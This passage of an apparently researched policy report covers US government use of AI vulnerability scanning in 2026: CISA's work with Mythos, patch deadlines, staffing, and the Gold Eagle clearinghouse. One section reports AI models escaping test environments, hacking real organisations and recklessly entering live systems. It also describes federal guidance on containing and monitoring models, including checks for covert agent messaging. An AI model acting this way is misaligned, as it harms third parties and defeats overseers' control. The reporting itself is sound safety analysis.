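Garrity found in a separate analysis that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing, according to The Hacker News. This supports Traynor less than it seems to. The number may be low partly because defenders found these flaws first and could often patch them before attackers knew about them. Attackers may also have exploited some flaws without anyone noticing.

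Seemant Sehgal, founder and chief executive of BreachLock, said that if nobody checks exploitability, "every finding lands with the same weight". For him, the real test was whether the output helped agencies prioritise or "just expands the backlog". BreachLock sells security testing, so it would benefit if agencies agreed.

Anthropic's figures suggest that Sehgal was right to worry about the backlog. In May, at most about 21,300 of the model's flags in open-source code were waiting for human review. By October, reviewers had checked roughly three times as many flags as in May, but about 23,000 were still waiting.

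Listing more flaws doesn't make software less secure, because the flaws were already there. An agency that learns of ten and fixes the worst three is safer than it was. The list can still do harm if it leaks, or if staff miss an urgent flaw among hundreds of trivial ones.

Waiting is also risky, because attackers with a good model could find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people are finding some of what Anthropic finds. The risk is lower for an agency's private code, which most attackers can't read.

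Some evidence also supports the warning from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs that AI coding assistants will keep refilling the backlog. The Hacker News cites the security companies 1Password and Veracode as finding that AI-written patches can create new security problems, and reports that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a risk. That is slightly below Krell's claim that these tools write insecure code more often than not, but still worrying.

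The backlog could still shrink, because the same models can help with the review and testing that new code normally has to pass before an agency uses it. Alberta built agents that review applications throughout development, checking each one against roughly 95 security controls on every pass. Anthropic published no figures on whether these agents catch flaws as fast as programmers add them.

### Federal deadlines for fixes

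In June, CISA issued a directive on patching meant to solve the problem Sehgal described. According to ExecutiveGov, it replaced two directives, one on internet-facing systems and one on flaws that attackers were known to be using.

The deadlines range from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least dangerous flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of CISA's criteria, and they must check whether anyone has already broken in.

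At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If the flaws Mythos found followed a similar pattern, only a few of a "large number" might be emergencies.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, to start meeting these deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and now works for the security company runZero, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days. CISA officials cited a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

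CISA has already set some short deadlines. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* on Tuesday, 27 October, that agencies had two days to deal with flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites. The flaws could let attackers take over government web servers without a password.

The directive suits a case like PHP, where thousands of organisations use the same software and attackers are already exploiting a publicly known flaw. It is poorly suited to a flaw that Mythos finds in an agency's own payroll program. Such a flaw normally has no public catalogue number, so it can't be on CISA's list of exploited flaws and can't meet all four criteria.

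The directive is also hard to apply in practice because it is largely about installing security updates, and no update exists for the payroll program until somebody writes one. It may still cover such flaws in principle, since it applies to agencies' systems in general. The agency could assess the flaw itself, and CISA could set a deadline in an emergency directive if the threat were serious enough. But people outside the agency might not know there was anything to fix.

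One scan could find some flaws with firm repair deadlines and others with none. If Mythos found a flaw in an open-source component, the flaw would normally get a public number once the maintainers disclosed it, and CISA's deadlines would then apply to every civilian agency using that component. A worse flaw in an agency's own code might have no fixed deadline. There is some reason to move faster on flaws that attackers already know about, but an agency's own code may protect its most sensitive records, so CISA would need some way to track these repairs too.

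### CISA's staff

CISA has fewer people for this work than it used to. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce to buyouts and budget cuts since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Axios also reported in May that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left last year, and that Trump's budget for next year proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time posts.

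The administration then seemed to change its mind. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees in the spring that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. In late June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 posts and said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). By 9 September, about 250 new hires had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances.

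No newer headcount seems to have come out. In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the GAO to study the cuts, saying Congress did not know enough about the changes at CISA (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. The agency was still rebuilding and had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

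It is unclear how many of the new posts, if any, will go to the Attack Surface Evaluation team. Andersen said CISA's priorities included its operational and cybersecurity divisions, which could well cover this kind of work. But checking what Mythos flags requires experienced staff, and new hires will need time to learn the systems after they get their clearances.

More reviewers at CISA would also help only with the first step, confirming flaws. If CISA confirms flaws faster but the agencies and their contractors don't add programmers to fix them, the unfinished work will pile up at the agencies instead.

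## Federal vulnerability work with AI, August to December 2026

Eight days after Reuters reported on CISA's scanning, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. It collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, and is supposed to get fixes to the organisations that need them. Microsoft and Anthropic offered defenders new tools in the autumn, while attackers increased their own use of AI.

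### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse Trump ordered in June. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July and said the system used the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that Gold Eagle got no new legal powers and perhaps no new money.

Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* says the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lists all three as managers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported the day after the launch that the administration had not said who would oversee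 daily operations. Most likely the Treasury is formally in charge and CISA does much of the technical work.

On 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software for processing large numbers of AI-assisted vulnerability reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The software feeds the existing Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. CISA uses VINCE for coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's makers privately and gives them time to fix it before the flaw becomes public. Some early news reports called VINCE "VINTS", and CyberScoop described it as new.

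Suppose a bank scans an open-source library with an AI model and finds what looks like a serious flaw. The bank can report it to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw seems real and whether someone has already reported it. If the report meets CISA's standards for disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE. Analysts at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can then contact the library's maintainers. Gold Eagle is also meant to send information about flaws and fixes to vendors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to tell them which fixes matter most.

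A team of government and industry engineers is supposed to help with the fixes, a senior White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But Gold Eagle is mainly for coordination, as SC Media pointed out, and does not order companies to fix flaws. It also doesn't replace ordinary disclosure programmes or the channels for reporting ongoing attacks.

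The same official said that closed-source models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help look for flaws. The Pentagon's involvement is a little odd, because Hegseth praised Gold Eagle for using frontier AI "alongside top American innovators" less than five months after he tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports, but the official said administrators were still working out how to distribute the findings without leaks. Two weeks later, Mayer Brown (2026) wrote that key questions about the initiative remained open. By 9 September, the Federal Transit Administration was urging public transit agencies to look at the initiative, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026). The government does not seem to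 have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many flaws it has confirmed, or how many patches have gone out as a result.

### The government's case and the experts' doubts

The government argues that AI now finds flaws so quickly that defenders need to coordinate. Otherwise, ten companies might scan the same library and each report the same flaw to its two volunteer maintainers. The White House said Gold Eagle would reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders a ranked list of problems they could act on.

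CISA has also been putting more emphasis on ranking in its other work. At the Black Hat security conference in August, its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization." In September the agency stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability roundups as part of the same shift, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026).

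A month after the launch, several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive they doubted Gold Eagle would do much to coordinate scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent" and that researchers around the world would go on scanning whatever they liked. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, didn't think anyone would see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw, but said it might suit flaws that need national coordination.

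Lorenc also thought the concern about validating reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had got much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Anthropic's results support this, since reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the reports of serious flaws they checked. But maintainers often disagreed with the model's severity ratings. If Lorenc is right, Gold Eagle could be more useful for ranking flaws than for confirming them.

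Moussouris said CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute said it would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC, which should help. The June order (Federal Register, 2026) expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but those recruits would presumably work for federal agencies, not for CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon.

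Moussouris also worried that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities is "a juicy target for adversaries", because attackers could break in once instead of targeting more than a thousand projects and companies separately. This seems the most serious of the objections. VINCE already held reports of unfixed flaws before Gold Eagle, so the danger isn't entirely new, but a successful clearinghouse would hold many more. A contractor's mistake could be enough to expose them, as happened with the "Private-CISA" repository in May.

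The experts' complaint that the Treasury lacked the expertise to manage vulnerability coordination is weaker. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, but reports to Gold Eagle go through a system that both organisations already use. The Treasury's role would matter more if it decided which flaws were handled first, since it might favour software that banks depend on. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which may partly explain why the Treasury was given the role.

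Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He said the private sector was doing a great job, and that if the government wanted to help, it should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry. Three industry projects had started in the preceding months: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Lorenc's company. Lorenc had a competing project to promote, but was less hostile than Stamos and hoped to work with the government.

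Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. A company might not want to admit to a flaw it can't yet fix, and Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws.

The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, confusingly called "CISA 2015". It limits companies' liability for sharing information about threats and defences, and gives them some protection from antitrust law and regulators. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The White House official warned in July that without a renewal, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley advised companies to ask their lawyers about other protections, such as contract terms,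 if the law lapsed.

The experts were most positive about spreading news of patches. The government knows a lot about what foreign spies and criminal gangs are after, so it could help developers decide what to fix first. It could also tell a power company how to reduce the danger when its specialised equipment has no patch. Users of old, unsupported software sometimes write their own patches, and Gold Eagle could tell others about them. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thought smaller operators such as local governments would benefit most, because they can't do this research themselves.

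The security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind working attacks by an average of seven days. Gold Eagle could be modestly useful if it shortened that gap for even a few widely used programs. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

### Gold Eagle and CISA's scanning

News reports and legal alerts about Gold Eagle do not link it to CISA's reported scanning of government code, although both involve CISA and Mythos and became public within the same two weeks. The White House official said Mythos would help find vulnerabilities, but The Record and CyberScoop did not report who would operate it or whose code it would examine.

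However, they do different jobs. Gold Eagle is for software that many organisations share, where somebody has to tell the maintainers privately and then warn everyone else. If Mythos finds a flaw in an agency's own payroll program, nobody outside the agency needs a patch, and CISA would have good reason to keep details of the flaw out of a system that outsiders use.

The two could still overlap when CISA's team finds a flaw in a commercial product or an open-source component. Gold Eagle or VINCE would be a natural place to send it. Moussouris also said that coordinating government agencies' own scanning would be a more "realistic win" than coordinating everyone's. CISA's scanning would be an obvious place to start, but there is no public evidence that Gold Eagle has begun coordinating agencies' scanning.

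### New tools for agencies and other defenders

On 8 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that selected agencies and partners could preview Microsoft's MDASH. Its AI agents work together to look for software flaws and check which are exploitable. That check could be very useful to agencies, since several security professionals who commented on CISA's scanning worried about long lists of flaws that nobody could rank.

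An agency with MDASH might be able to scan its own code without waiting for CISA. The findings would then go to people closer to those who could change the code, which seems to have helped in Alberta. Running the tool in a government cloud also partly settles where an agency's code goes, which is still an open question for CISA's use of Mythos. But MDASH is only in preview for selected customers, and the preview doesn't show how well it works on old government software.

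Anthropic's Cyber Mission, launched on 8 October, focuses mostly on critical infrastructure and open-source software. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the infrastructure programme would combine Claude models and Anthropic's engineers with the expertise of outside companies. These include the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks, the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, and the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen and Deloitte.

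For government systems, the main news was about the states. Anthropic said it had offered frontier models and technical support to more than half of them, and to large infrastructure operators, for scanning and patching code, responding to attacks or running red-team exercises. The company did not give results, and the offers alone don't show that any programme is running. In Johnson's account, the announcement did not mention CISA's scanning or a new service for federal civilian agencies. Some of the consultancies do a lot of federal technology work, so agencies might eventually benefit through their contractors, but that is a guess.

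Anthropic said that critical infrastructure was hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix", and that it would start with a small group of providers to learn what worked. Its long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching. That would address the slowest part of the work, although someone would still have to take responsibility for changes to government systems, such as those that pay benefits.

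According to Wiley's alert, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure.

On 7 July, the day after the Reuters story, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced plans for a more ambitious project called Cyber Shield. Asokan reported that this custom system of AI agents would find vulnerabilities in old systems and coordinate repairs at a national level. The UK announced Cyber Shield before building it, whereas the public learned of CISA's scanning from unnamed sources after it had begun. CISA's team had reportedly found flaws while Cyber Shield was still a plan.

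### Models that broke into real systems during tests

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

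Nextgov/FCW reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The Census Bureau and the SEC publish a lot of data, so the agents might not have broken in to get it, but the attempt to hack the Education Department's site is harder to excuse.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models, including Mythos 5, entered real outside systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in those four cases.

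CISA could still use Mythos on government code, because a model that only reads a copy of the code in a sealed environment has little opportunity to do harm. The risk grows when the model runs the program to check a suspected flaw. The copy might still contain the address of a live database and a working password, and a model that treated the database as part of a test might alter real benefits records. CISA can guard against this by removing the passwords, using invented data and cutting off the network. But these precautions only work if somebody sets up the environment correctly, which didn't happen in Anthropic's tests.

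An audit is also a milder task than a hacking test, because the model has to find weaknesses, not break in. The concern would be greater if CISA also let Mythos probe agencies' live networks, which seemed to be part of the plan Washington Technology described in June. There are no public reports of Mythos damaging a government system during CISA's work, but CISA has not said how it isolates the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of this is due to luck.

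### The October guidance on isolating models

In October, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre published guidance on keeping AI models inside their test environments. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. CyberScoop's Johnson called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject.

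It recommends strong technical limits on the test environment, and separate monitoring to check that a model does not reach tools or privileges it shouldn't have. Security teams should also examine the software that controls the model, the machine it runs on and the wider network. Each layer should be able to block unauthorised internet access or detect unusual behaviour. Testers should search for signs that agents have left themselves a way back in or are secretly passing messages to each other.

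The agencies warned against relying only on other AI systems to monitor a model. However, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured a mixture of human oversight, technical limits and AI, close to what the guidance recommends.

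The rest concerns management. Companies should have policies for when to shut down a model or test, let independent outside auditors assess their controls, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The guidance is voluntary and addressed to AI companies that test models. As Johnson describes it, it does not set rules for agencies that use a finished model on their own code, so it would not govern CISA's scanning. Most of the advice would still be useful to those agencies. An agency that runs Mythos on a copy of its payments system needs a sealed network and a person who can stop the work, much as a company testing a model does. It would be strange for CISA not to follow its own advice, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

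Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted stronger measures. In a letter, they urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, and asked agencies to make more use of AI for defence, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). CyberScoop published that article two days before its story on the guidance.

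### The autumn attacks and the Treasury breach

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

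If the British assessment also holds for US agencies, they may gain more at the moment from installing existing patches than from searching private code for unknown flaws. CISA's new patch deadlines are meant to speed up patching. The PHP flaws that CISA told agencies to deal with in October are an example of flaws that need urgent patching, though DiMolfetta reported that the extent of successful attacks was unclear. Scanning still matters for an agency's public websites, where an attacker might otherwise find a flaw first.

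In late November, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) took some systems offline after an unauthorised user got into part of them. The CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026). Bracken does not report how the intruder got into FinCEN's systems, or that AI was involved. The intruder could have used a stolen password, which a source-code audit would do little to prevent. The breach is therefore not evidence that CISA's scanning failed, or that more of it would have helped.

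The breach is still awkward for the Treasury, which manages Gold Eagle. FinCEN is a separate part of the department, and Gold Eagle's cases go into a system at Carnegie Mellon, so the breach doesn't show that the clearinghouse is unsafe. But it may well deter companies from reporting their unfixed flaws to a Treasury programme.

Four financial regulators faced questions about their own security at a House hearing on 1 December. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said his agency was turning a "critical eye" on its "public-facing portals". Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said the Fed worked closely with the financial sector to understand how firms used AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities. In Bracken's account, none of the regulators mentioned CISA's scanning or Gold Eagle. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that they were taking the threat seriously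 and said that from January Congress would no longer turn "a blind eye to cyber threats".

### CISA's leadership

CISA still has an acting director, Nick Andersen, who has held the post since February. The law normally limits acting officials to 210 days, but the count restarts when a nominee withdraws, as Sean Plankey did in April, so Andersen's time was due to run out in November. Starks (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, that the administration was looking for a way to keep him, possibly by changing his title to "senior official performing the duties of" the director.

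Trump nominated Michael LoSapio of Palantir later that month. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, had told Starks that a nomination would pause the time limit, so Andersen can probably stay until the Senate acts. Starks's sources had said the administration wanted someone with a high profile, such as a person from a well-known technology company, and LoSapio's background fits that description.

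Andersen has support from both parties. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said he would gladly back Andersen for the permanent job. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, credited Andersen with bringing "much-needed stability" after a year of chaos, and worried that an unnecessary change of leader could undo it. But Montgomery thought a Senate-confirmed director would be better placed to argue for CISA's priorities at the White House. That could matter for programmes like Gold Eagle, where CISA shares control with two much larger departments.

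Whoever leads the agency will also have to replace Lindsey Cerkovnik, its vulnerability response chief. She helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws and was leaving after nearly six years to start a new role in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).
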